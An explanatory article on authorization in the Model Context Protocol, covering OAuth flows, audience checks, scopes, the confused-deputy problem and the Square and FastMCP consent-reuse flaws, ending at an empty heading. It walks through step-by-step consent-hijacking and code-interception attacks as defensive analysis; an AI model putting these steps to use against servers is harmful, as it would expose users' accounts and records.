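# Least-Privilege Authorization and the Confused Deputy in the Model Context Protocol

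## The protocol, the confused deputy and the development of the authorization rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024. Before then, according to *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source required its own custom implementation. In December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI. By then developers were downloading MCP software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), and *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reports more than 10,000 active public servers.

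Many of those servers reach private files, business records or payment accounts, so the protocol has rules about who may use them. The rules deal with two old concerns in computer security. One is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The other is the confused deputy, a program that is misled into using its own authority for a requester who lacks it.

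### How a request travels

Suppose a user of Claude Desktop asks for the weather in San Francisco. The application, called the MCP host, has already connected to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools. For each server, the host has created an MCP client to manage the connection. Each client requests a list of tools from its server. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the list contains a calculator and a weather tool, `weather_current`, each with a plain English description and a schema of its inputs. The host combines the tools from all its servers into one registry for the language model. The model selects `weather_current` and fills in the city, the client sends the call, and the server runs the tool and returns text giving the weather as 68°F and partly cloudy. The model uses that text to write its answer.

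Servers are not supposed to read the whole conversation or see into one another. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full history, passes each server only what it needs, and enforces the user's consent. This separation does not hold inside the host, where text from every server can reach the same model.

Nobody needs permission to read the weather. Private files are another matter, and for servers reached over the web MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The MCP client asks for access, the user consents, an authorization server issues an access token, and the MCP server checks the token. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, set out the exchange step by step:

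1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the HTTP status code 401 and points to a metadata document. The refusal should also list the scopes, or named permissions such as `files:read`, that the request needs.
2. The client fetches the document, finds in it the authorization server on which the MCP server relies, and looks up that server's own addresses.
3. Unless it already has one, the client obtains a client ID, the identifier by which the authorization server recognises it.
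4. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the MCP server for which it wants a token and includes a value derived from a secret that the client keeps to itself.
5. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with an authorization code.
6. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Somebody who intercepts the code alone cannot redeem it.
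7. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, as it must on every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server and no other.

### Hardy's compiler

A valid token shows that a user allowed a client to make certain requests, but not who prompted a particular request. Programs had this problem long before OAuth. *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what its author, Norm Hardy, called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

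Tymshare kept a compiler in the directory SYSX. The staff wanted statistics on which language features customers used, so they had the compiler record them in a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its home directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's billing records were also in SYSX, in the file (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

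Hardy considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to the directory. A ban on (SYSX)BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence. Hardy traced the trouble to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler held some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for which file.

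Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turned the story into a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
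4. As a consequence of the request, D performs o on r.

At Tymshare, o was writing and r was the billing file. The conditions do not require malice, a stolen password or a bug in the deputy's code.

Read literally, the first condition would make every ordinary run of the compiler a case of a confused deputy. The customer had no right to write to the statistics file either, yet the compiler wrote there on every run, as Tymshare intended. Gallo's model allows a party's privileges to include operations that it is entitled to cause, as well as those that it performs itself. On that reading, the customer was entitled to cause an entry in (SYSX)STAT but not any change to (SYSX)BILL. Somebody still has to decide what each user may cause, which is a large part of the authorization work in a system with many tools.

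Gallo calls the compiler's power over SYSX ambient authority. Such authority applies to everything a program does, and the program never has to specify which permission it is using because the system checks only whether it has one. Tymshare first tried to fix this with a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and act under either its own licence or the customer's rights, but some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

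Least privilege can also help by limiting the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not remove the confusion. The compiler needed to write to only one file in SYSX, (SYSX)STAT, but its licence covered every file there. Had Tymshare restricted the licence to that one file, the billing records would have survived. A customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics, a case that Hardy reminded readers to protect against.

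An MCP server that uses its own credentials at another company's service is in roughly the same position as the compiler in the original confused deputy example. The same is true of an AI application connected to several servers, if text that the model reads can influence which tools it chooses.

### Five revisions of the rules

The first revision of MCP, in November 2024, had no authorization rules. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left authorization out of the core specification and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. The rules were probably omitted because people ran servers on their own machines, where strangers on the internet had no connection to them. Simon Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) described the first working version, in which the Claude Desktop app started each server as a process and exchanged messages with it over standard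 input and output, the channels that programs on one machine use to pass text to each other.

The March 2025 revision added authorization and a new transport for servers on the web. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) announced an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. In the example in the March text (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the MCP server was also the authorization server, though a note permitted a separate one. However, clients had to look for the authorization server's metadata at a fixed location on the MCP server's domain and, if they found none, try the default paths `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` on that domain.

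Developers complained that this required everyone who wrote an MCP server to run an authorization server as well. On 3 April, Aaron Parecki (2025), who directs identity standards at the login company Okta and edits OAuth specifications, pointed out in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* that OAuth had always treated the two servers as separate roles. The authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server, usually an API, only has to validate them. One program can play both roles, or two unrelated services can divide them. MCP combined them mainly because of its lookup rule. Clients fetched the authorization server's metadata from the MCP server's address, so whatever answered at that address had to be an authorization server.

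The remedy was another OAuth specification, Protected Resource Metadata, which became a published standard later that month. Under this specification, an MCP server publishes a short document that names its authorization server, so the client knows where to request authorization. A user can still connect to a new service by supplying one address, which Parecki considered a good design goal.

Parecki agreed with the critics only in part. Some of them wanted MCP servers to accept tokens straight from a company's central login system, which Parecki thought mixed up the roles again. In Parecki's view, an MCP server should have a corresponding authorization server whose tokens work only at that MCP server, and a token that also worked at the company's ordinary API would be a bad idea. The extra server did not have to be much of a burden, because it needs no login page or user accounts. PayPal's,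 for example, immediately redirected the user's browser to PayPal's existing login and consent page.

The June 2025 revision adopted the proposal. Its list of changes classified MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, and its text (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required each protected server to name at least one authorization server, which could run alongside it or belong to someone else. Clients also had to state which server they wanted a token for. The revision settled who has to run which component, but it could not rule out confused deputies, because an MCP server with an entirely separate authorization server may still hold its own authority at the services behind it.

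The same revision added a page of security best practices that includes the confused deputy among the attacks it describes. The page uses Hardy's term more narrowly than Hardy did, for an attack on MCP proxy servers, which access another company's service as a single OAuth client on behalf of many MCP clients.

In November 2025 the protocol added a new way to identify clients. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) recommended that a client publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its ID, so that it need not register with each authorization server first. Parecki had suggested this in April, citing the social network Bluesky. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed* (2026) still described the June revision as more widely implemented than the November one.

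The revision of 28 July 2026 added checks on the issuer, the authorization server from which a reply or credential comes. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, a client must compare any issuer named in a reply with the one it recorded beforehand, and it may not use one authorization server's client credentials at another. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counted six refinements of this sort and found no fundamentally new concept among them. These refinements matter more in MCP than in older deployments because one application may deal with many servers, each with a different authorization server, and can more easily mix them up. The July text is still current in December 2026, and the draft of the next revision contains only minor changes so far.

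### Where the rules stop

Authorization in MCP is still optional, so a server can conform to the specification without it. Under the specification, servers on the web that do implement authorization "should" follow its rules as a whole, which in technical standards is a strong recommendation, while individual requirements within the rules use the stricter "must". The rules cover only the traffic between client and server. MCP does not govern how an application uses its language model or what it does with the text that tools return.

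Servers that run locally over standard input and output should not follow the OAuth rules. They take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts, where a user may have stored an access key. The protocol then provides no consent screen, and the key grants whatever access its creator allowed.

A local server may also have direct access to the computer, without a key. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that applications warn users that such servers run "with the same privileges as the client", and that they start the servers in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with little access by default. Without a sandbox, a local server that only needs to read one folder can generally read and change everything that the application can. This is ambient authority again, and it is broader than at Tymshare, where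 the compiler's licence covered only one directory.

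## A token for one server: audience checks, the passthrough ban and scopes

Suppose a user asks an AI application to summarise a file on a server at `mcp.example.com`, the address used in the Model Context Protocol's own examples. The client's first request carries no token, so the file server rejects it with status 401 and names one scope, `files:read`. The client then asks the authorization server for that scope. It includes the file server's full address in the `resource` parameter, both in this request and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. OAuth calls this parameter a resource indicator. It specifies the token's audience, meaning the service that may accept the token. Once the user has approved and the client has sent the token, the file server checks that the token names it as the audience and returns the file.

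Then the user asks for a correction to the file. The client sends a write request with the token it already has. That token is genuine and has the right audience, but it does not include permission to write, so the server replies with 403 instead of 401, along with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scope `files:write`. The client should return to the authorization server and request both scopes, because a token for `files:write` alone would let it save the file but not read it. The user approves again and the client retries. MCP calls this step-up authorization. Clients should retry only a few times before they treat the refusal as permanent.

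### The same token at another server

Suppose the same company runs another MCP server for its legal department's documents, which relies on the same authorization server and also uses the scope name `files:read`. Anyone who has broken into the file server receives the user's token with every request and can present it to the legal server. Only the token's audience is wrong, since its signature is valid, it has not expired and its scope has the right name.

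If the legal server checks the audience, it refuses the stolen token with a 401. Otherwise, it returns any document the user may read, so a break-in at one server also exposes documents on the other. The check cannot stop a thief from using the token at the file server itself, so Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires secure token storage and recommends short token lifetimes.

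The check works only if the authorization server supports the `resource` parameter, which clients must send whether or not it does. A server that ignores the parameter may issue a token for itself, or for the company's ordinary API, as the API gateway company Zuplo explains in its glossary. The MCP server must then reject a token that the user obtained in good faith, and a developer in a hurry can remove the error by deleting the check. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) found audience mismatches and tokens forwarded without proper verification among the faults in public MCP repositories. In one repository, zen-mcp-server, a mismatch blocked requests entirely.

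### Why a server may not forward the client's token

Many MCP servers connect to another service on the user's behalf. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 119 remote MCP servers that use OAuth and found that 81 of them do this. Suppose the file server keeps its files with a cloud storage company. The easiest approach for its developer would be to accept any token the client sends and forward it to the storage service. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

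The Model Context Protocol's security guidance gives several reasons for the passthrough ban. Rate limits, request validation and monitoring may depend on a token's audience, and a client that can use its token directly at the storage service can bypass any such controls on the MCP server. The MCP server may also be unable to decode a token from another company's authorization server, and so be unable to tell its clients apart, while the storage service may log the requests under an identity other than the MCP server's. Investigators would then struggle to reconstruct who did what.

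The remaining danger is that the storage service may accept a token as already checked because it came through the MCP server, when nobody has checked it. A person with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a relay to extract data. A developer who only wants a relay today may also need to add controls later, which is easier if the tokens were separate from the start.

A conforming server therefore works with two tokens. It accepts the client's token for requests to itself and does not forward it. To call the storage service, the MCP server acts as an OAuth client and obtains a token meant for that service from the service's authorization server.

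This is more work and creates new places to make mistakes. The MCP server needs a client ID at the storage service, has to protect its users' storage tokens, and must match the right token to each request. If it picks the wrong one, one user's request runs with another user's access. Sharing a single client ID among all users also makes possible the consent attack that affected Square's server. So even with the passthrough ban, the MCP server can still become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

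### How access grows

The file server made least privilege easy by naming a single scope. When a server's 401 response names none, the client requests every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata.

Model Context Protocol justifies the rule on the grounds that an MCP client is a general-purpose program that lacks specialist knowledge of each service and cannot judge which scopes matter. The user and the authorization server can decide on the consent screen instead. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic functions, so the rule does little harm if developers keep the list short. However, the same guidance counts publishing every possible scope as a common mistake, and when a developer makes it, the fallback produces a token with scopes like `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*`. The user may not be able to correct this, because somebody who wants a file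 summarised has little basis for deciding whether the application needs `db:*`.

Access can also grow after the first consent, because a step-up request combines the scopes the client has already requested with the ones the server has just named. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, of the API company WunderGraph, describes what happened without this rule. Soormally was testing the company's MCP server with a client from the official TypeScript SDK. The tool `get_employees` needed `employees:read`, and `update_employee_mood` needed `employees:write`. When the server asked for the write scope, the client replaced the read scope with it. The next request needed the read scope, so the client requested that and lost the write scope. This cycle repeated endlessly, and the browser opened for a new authorization each time.

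Under the specification at the time, servers were supposed to prevent this by listing the client's existing scopes in each refusal. Soormally objected that a server would have to inspect each client's token to do so, and that the refusal would no longer describe what the operation required. It made more sense for the server to name the scopes for the operation and for the client to keep track of the scopes it had accumulated. The July 2026 revision divides the work this way, so servers also do not have to remember a client's earlier scopes.

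The loop is gone, but the scopes now only accumulate. If a user lets the application correct one file in the morning, it can still change files in the afternoon, when the user only needs it to read them. An authorization server may grant less than the client requests, and MCP servers should accept a narrower token, but the rules include no step for the client to give up a scope when the task ends. Servers may also ask for more than the operation needs. The recommended practice is to add related scopes that people commonly use together, so that users see fewer prompts, and a server may also include scopes it expects the client to need soon.

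Even so, starting with few permissions limits what a thief gains from a token stolen early on, provided that the client can request more later. A user of the code editor Cursor complained in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that the program showed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to approve more access without logging out. Such a limitation gives developers a good reason to request all permissions at the start.

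### What a scope cannot express

The scope `files:read` covers a type of operation, so our user, who wanted a summary of one file, has allowed the client to read every file the server offers under that scope. The GitHub leak depended on a similarly broad token, which covered both private and public repositories.

The scope has no end date either. The access token expires, but the client may also hold a refresh token that lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. The scope also doesn't specify why the client wants the file or who may receive its contents. Once the file server has returned the text, the host can pass it to a tool on a different server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that MCP has no field for a server to declare how sensitive the data it receives may be, so the host has nothing to check before sending.

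An OAuth extension lets clients make more precise requests by sending structured `authorization_details` instead of a bare scope name. Plushcap's summary of a post by the login company SSOJet suggests using them to limit access to a single project or a limited time. In a draft for the internet standards body IETF, Lombardo (2025) proposed that a server could specify which details are missing when it refuses a request, much as MCP servers now specify scopes. MCP's authorization rules do not include the `authorization_details` extension.

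With it, our user could approve reading one report until Friday. The file server could enforce both limits, because every request names a file and arrives at a known time. Limits on purpose or recipient could appear on the consent screen and in the logs, but they would be much harder to enforce, because the file server can't control what the application does with the text afterwards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for a decision at each tool call that considers whose authority the application is using and for what task, as well as whether it holds a valid credential.

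### When the employer decides

In a company, the user may not be the right person to give consent. Employees had to connect each server separately, sometimes with personal accounts, and security staff had no central control over what employees approved. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension that became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the employer.

The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange. The employee signs in to the AI application through the company's identity provider, the service that manages its logins. The client then asks the provider for a signed statement for a particular MCP server. The provider checks the employee's groups and role against the administrator's policy and issues the statement if the employee qualifies. The client exchanges this for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server.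 The employee sees no consent screen for that server. The server's operator can still limit the token. Atlassian, for example, issues its own scoped tokens after validating the employer's statement.

An administrator can withdraw access in one place, and work data is less likely to end up in a personal account. But the employer grants access by job, not by task, so an employee may receive a set of connected servers at first login without asking for any of them. The identity provider also has no role after it grants access. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) notes that the extension determines whether a user may connect and with what scope, but does not inspect individual actions after that.

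### Servers that do not check the caller

These rules protect users only if developers implement them. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript and found that authorization was missing, cached or reused across callers in 2,846 of them (46.4%).

Their program, MCPAuthChecker, located where tool calls start to run in each server's code. It then traced the possible paths to sensitive operations, such as running a command, changing a file or contacting another service, and looked for an authorization check that applied to the particular call. When a check's effect was unclear from the code, the researchers ran the server, sent it tool calls through a proxy and recorded whether the operation succeeded. On a sample of 100 projects, the authorization analysis had a recall of 92.3% for Python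 and 90.1% for JavaScript, with false positive rates between 4% and 5%. Errors of that size could shift the overall figure by a few points but would not make the problem rare.

Cached authorization is the pattern closest to Hardy's story. Some of the servers log in to Slack once, at startup, with a powerful token and then use that token for every tool call, regardless of who makes the call. A caller with no access to the company's Slack account can ask such a server to read or post messages. The server uses its own access to carry out the request, which meets all of Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy. The attacker doesn't need to steal the token, and Slack receives a request that looks like any other from that account.

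The 46.4% is the share of servers whose code becomes unsafe as soon as a second caller can reach it, not the share that an attacker could exploit today. For the attack to work, a stranger must be able to send calls to the server, and a local server that communicates over standard input and output normally has one caller, the application that started it. Huang and colleagues studied published code instead of live installations, and they do not separate local servers from those on the web.

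MCP's OAuth rules would help with only some of these servers, since they are optional for web servers and do not cover local servers that communicate over standard input and output. A web server that follows the rules must validate a token on every request, which shuts out anonymous callers. It could still use one shared Slack credential for every caller with a valid token, since the rules do not determine how a server assigns its own credentials to callers.

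Most of the live servers in two samples did not use OAuth. Among 7,973 that Zhou and colleagues found on the web, 40.55% had no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the servers without authentication that they examined looked like tests or demonstrations, but one let anybody query more than 5,000 customer records. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. In a wider pool of 640 servers, the same audit counted 687 tools that ran operating system commands and required no credentials. The two samples are too different to yield one reliable rate of OAuth use.

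### State handles

Huang and colleagues proposed that servers tie each caller to a session, created in the `initialize` step that used to open every MCP connection. The July 2026 revision removed both the step and sessions. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) explains that sessions never had a consistent meaning. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one for as long as they ran, so a server could not rely on a session to hold data such as a shopping basket.

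Servers now use handles for this. A tool called `create_basket` returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in later calls to add items or check out. Because the handle is ordinary text, it ends up in chat logs and in prompts for other agents, where somebody else may find it. If the server looks up the basket by its handle alone, that person can change or buy its contents.

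The 2026 rules therefore prohibit servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. A server should store the basket under both the handle and the user's ID, take the user's ID from the verified token on each request, and refuse the handle if the two do not match. Alexander compares this to a Google Doc: anyone may have its address in their browser history, but a separate access list controls who can open it. The old session IDs needed the same check, but the official Python SDK routed requests by session ID without verifying that the caller had created the session.

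Unlike one of Hardy's capabilities, then, a handle should only name a thing and not authorize its use, which makes sense for an identifier that a model copies from one message to the next. A server without authentication has no verified user to check against, so the handle is the only credential. For that case, Alexander recommends generating the handle with at least 128 bits of randomness and limiting its lifetime.

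## The Square server: how an attacker could reuse a user's consent

An MCP client needs a client ID before it can ask an authorization server for a token. Developers traditionally get one by filling in a form on a company's website, which works for an application that connects to a few known services. But an MCP client may connect to a server that its developers have never heard of. The protocol first addressed this with dynamic client registration, in which the client sends its name and a redirect address and immediately receives a client ID. The authorization server later sends the user's browser to that address with an authorization code.

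Most companies' authorization servers did not support dynamic registration. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 servers tested (4%) did. GitHub, Google and Facebook do not support it, according to *OAuth Proxy*, part of the documentation for FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers. A server that gives a client ID to any program that requests one will also give one to spammers and phishers, and few companies wanted to risk a working login system for a new protocol.

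Developers therefore built MCP proxy servers. A proxy runs its own authorization server, which registers any MCP client. The proxy itself uses a single client ID, which its operator obtained by hand, at the company's existing authorization server. Suppose a shop owner wants an AI application to read sales records at a payment company. The application registers with the proxy, and the proxy sends the owner's browser to the payment company under the proxy's client ID. Once the owner approves, the proxy receives a token for the payment company and keeps it. It then sends the application its own authorization code, which the application exchanges for a token that works only at the proxy. This complies with the ban on token passthrough, but all the applications that use the proxy appear to the payment company as one client.

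### How the attack works

Many authorization servers remember a user's consent and skip the question next time. Behind a proxy, that remembered consent covers every application that uses the proxy, including ones the user has never seen. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists four conditions that together make an attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the other company's authorization server.
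- The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, each with its own client ID.
- The other company's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent.
- The proxy does not get the user's consent for each MCP client before it sends the browser on to that server.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. A user connects an ordinary MCP client through the proxy and approves. The other company's authorization server stores its consent cookie.
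2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for the new client.
4. The user clicks. The other company's authorization server finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The proxy sends its own authorization code to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and calls the proxy's tools with the user's access.

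The proxy is the deputy, and the authority it uses on the attacker's behalf is the user's earlier consent to its client ID. This fits Gallo's definition because the attacker has no right to read the shop's records but can get the proxy, which does, to read them. The attacker never learns the owner's password or sees the payment company's token. Audience checks do not help because the proxy issued the attacker's token for use at the proxy.

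### Approval in the wrong browser

An obvious fix is for the proxy to show its own consent page naming the MCP client. The payments company Square had such a page on its MCP server. Users first approved the client on that page, then continued to Square's ordinary authorization server, which remembered earlier approvals.

The researchers at Obsidian Security got past the page by registering a test client, starting an authorization in their own browser and approving it themselves. When Square's MCP server redirected them to Square's authorization server, they captured the link for the victim to open instead of following it. The link took the victim's browser straight to the authorization server, which found the existing consent for the shared client ID and didn't prompt the victim again. The MCP server then sent its authorization code to the researchers' address. With one click from the victim,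 the researchers gained whatever access the victim had granted earlier, which could include transaction history and bank account details.

The consent page failed because the MCP server did not tie the approval to a browser. When the victim's browser came back from Square's authorization server, the MCP server could not tell that somebody had approved the client in a different browser. This is cross-site request forgery, and OAuth has had a defense against it for years. When the user approves, the server sets a cookie in that browser and stores a matching random value, called the state, which is sent to the other authorization server and back. If a browser returns with the state but without the cookie, as the victim's would have, the server refuses to issue an authorization code.

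If the server sets the cookie when somebody opens the consent page, a browser can pass the check without any approval. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore forbids setting the cookie before the user approves. Each state value should also work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

Somebody else had already reported the flaw to Square. The company's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that clients could register, which would have stopped new attackers. But the restriction applied only to new registrations. The server still accepted older clients with whatever addresses they had, so the attack still worked for anyone who had registered before the fix. Checking the returning browser would have covered both old and new clients.

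Obsidian Security also describes an unnamed company's MCP server that had no consent step. The company's authorization server treated the proxy as a trusted client and never asked users to approve it, while the proxy read the final redirect address from data in the link without checking it. An attacker did not have to register a client. The specification's four conditions therefore describe a common form of the attack but do not cover every variant. The server also passed tokens through. The token it issued contained the victim's username and access key, so an attacker could call the company's API directly, whereas at Square the attacker had to go through the MCP server's tools.

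Obsidian reported these flaws in July and August 2025, and the companies fixed them in late September. On 25 November, MCP's security guidance gained explicit instructions on consent pages, cookies and state checks.

The approval cookie also needs protection. In a test on the MCP server of the website builder Wix, the researchers showed that an attacker who controlled any Wix subdomain could pass the check by planting the attacker's own approval cookie in a victim's browser. They simulated the subdomain takeover on their own machine, so a real attack would also need a flaw that gave the attacker control of a subdomain. The current guidance requires cookie names to begin with `__Host-`, a prefix that makes browsers reject cookies planted from another subdomain.

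### The same error in a shared library

FastMCP includes a proxy, so one mistake in it can affect many servers. In October 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) listed an account takeover flaw in all FastMCP versions before 2.13.0. The proxy had not asked users to approve individual clients, and the fix was a consent page, according to Miggo's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx*. That put the library in roughly the same position Square had been in.

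The next flaw, in FastMCP, was the one that Obsidian had found at Square. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) gives its publication date as 31 March 2026, four months after MCP's guidance changed. The advisory, reproduced in *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), describes an attacker who approves a malicious client, captures the link to GitHub and lures a victim into opening it. GitHub skips its consent page for a client that the user has already authorized, and FastMCP did not check that the returning browser was the one used to approve the client. Version 3.2.0 fixed this.

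The finder tested the attack only with GitHub but concluded from the code that it would work with any login provider that skips repeat consent. The advisory reasonably does not blame those providers. GitHub receives only the proxy's client ID and cannot determine which application is behind it.

A third flaw followed in May. Aikido (2026) reported that versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 could, in some configurations, silently reuse remembered approvals when another website had sent the user's browser to the server. Version 3.3.0 shows the consent page again in that case.

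FastMCP now asks for consent every time by default, because of an attack that a browser check cannot stop. A user tries to connect to a malicious MCP server, and that server's authorization server redirects the browser to a legitimate proxy. Everything happens in one browser, so the cookies match and the check passes. The only sign of the attack the user sees is a consent page naming a server they did not mean to connect to. Operators can still turn off both the consent page and the browser check. One of the settings also suppresses the security warning, on the assumption that equivalent protection exists elsewhere.

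### Flaws in 119 live servers

Zhou and colleagues looked for this kind of error across the web. About two in five of the servers they found had no authentication, so an attacker would not need anyone's consent. Of the servers that used OAuth, they tested 119 in depth. They recorded an MCP client's traffic, reconstructed each authorization from first request to token, and then changed individual values to see whether the server would reject the changes. Every server had at least one flaw, and they found 325 in total. They confirmed each flaw by hand but did not take over real accounts, so the figure counts missing or weak checks, not completed break-ins.

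On 114 of the servers, anybody could register a client with any redirect address. The user may still see a consent page, so this alone does not allow a one-click takeover. But 72 servers did not show the redirect address on that page, which is often the best clue that something is wrong. Such registration flaws were still appearing in August 2026, when OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) listed one in the monitoring tool Coroot.

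On 81 servers, a client could omit or weaken Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), which lets a client redeem an authorization code only if it has the original secret. The client sends a SHA-256 hash of the secret, called the challenge, with its authorization request. When it later sends the secret itself, the server hashes it and issues a token only if the hash matches the challenge.

Someone who sees the challenge cannot work out the secret from it. This protection disappears if the server accepts requests without a challenge. It is much weaker if the server accepts the "plain" method, in which the challenge is the secret itself and anyone who sees the first request learns it. MCP clients must refuse to use authorization servers that do not advertise PKCE, but attackers write their own requests, so the server must require PKCE. One server that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted both a substituted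 redirect address and a request without a challenge, so an attacker could divert a victim's code and redeem it straight away.

PKCE would not have protected Square's users. It shows that whoever redeems a code also started the request, and in the Square attack the attacker did both.

The rates from the 119 servers do not describe MCP servers in general. All 119 supported dynamic registration, because the researchers could not automate tests of servers that required manual registration. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 supported dynamic registration. From these, the researchers removed duplicates, servers that failed to connect, 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and others. Servers with open registration are the most likely to have registration flaws, and those behind company controls may be better maintained. Servers without OAuth are not necessarily safer. *Exposed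 by Design* found that the fixed tokens in the cases it reported were often predictable or empty.

### Consent pages and redirect addresses

The most direct remedy for the shared client ID is to ask the user to approve each client separately. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes it requests and the redirect address. Together with the browser check, this blocks the attack that Obsidian used against Square. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP server* describes a library that supplies the details for the page and handles the cookie, so the developer only has to design the page.

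A user may still approve an attacker's client by mistake. A client that registers dynamically chooses its own name, so an attacker can use the name of a well-known application. The redirect address is harder to fake, but a shop owner checking last week's sales may not know which address to expect.

Exact redirect matching prevents an attacker from diverting a legitimate client's authorization code, because the authorization server rejects any request whose redirect address differs from the one the client registered. Zhou and colleagues found 28 servers that did not fully enforce this. But exact matching does not stop an attacker who registers their own address, since the address in the request then matches the registration. Some operators therefore restrict registration to addresses on the user's own computer, links that open a particular app, and approved domains. Obsidian Security considers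 this effective, and it probably is if the operator also reviews old registrations. However, a new web-based client then has to wait for the operator's approval, which dynamic registration was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Client IDs that are web addresses

The protocol's preferred way to identify clients is now the client ID metadata document, in which a client describes itself and whose web address serves as the client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the document to list the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server fetches the document, checks that the ID inside exactly matches the document's web address, and rejects any redirect address not on the list. An attacker cannot add a redirect address to another company's document, and the consent page can show a domain that the server has verified.

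The attacker can still publish a document on their own domain. Dissanayaka (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that a document identifies a client without authenticating a particular copy of that client, so the authorization server still has to decide whom to trust.

These documents help more when a company's own authorization server accepts them, because the server can then deal with each MCP client directly, without a proxy. A proxy can also accept them, as FastMCP's does, while keeping a single client ID at the company behind it. The shared consent then remains, and the proxy still needs consent for each client.

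Metadata documents do not stop one program on the user's computer from impersonating another. Desktop applications commonly receive their codes at `localhost`, which means "this computer" on every machine and does not identify a particular program. As the login company Stytch explains, a malicious program on the same machine can present the real application's metadata address, listen on the same port and collect the code when the user approves. Dynamic registration has the same weakness, and PKCE does not prevent the attack if the malicious program started the request. The Model Context Protocol rules require authorization servers to display the redirect hostname and recommend an extra warning for clients that use only `localhost`, but the hostname is the same for the real program and the impostor, and stronger proof of a client's identity is optional.

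Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only three supported Client ID Metadata Documents. The share may have risen since the July 2026 revision, which came after the test and deprecated dynamic registration. FastMCP accepts the documents by default. GitLab's *Implement Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD) for MCP Authorization (SEP-991)* proposes supporting them on GitLab's own MCP server, partly because dynamic registration keeps adding clients to the company's database. Clients may still fall back on dynamic registration when a server supports nothing newer, so operators have little reason to switch quickly.

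### Codes sent to the wrong authorization server

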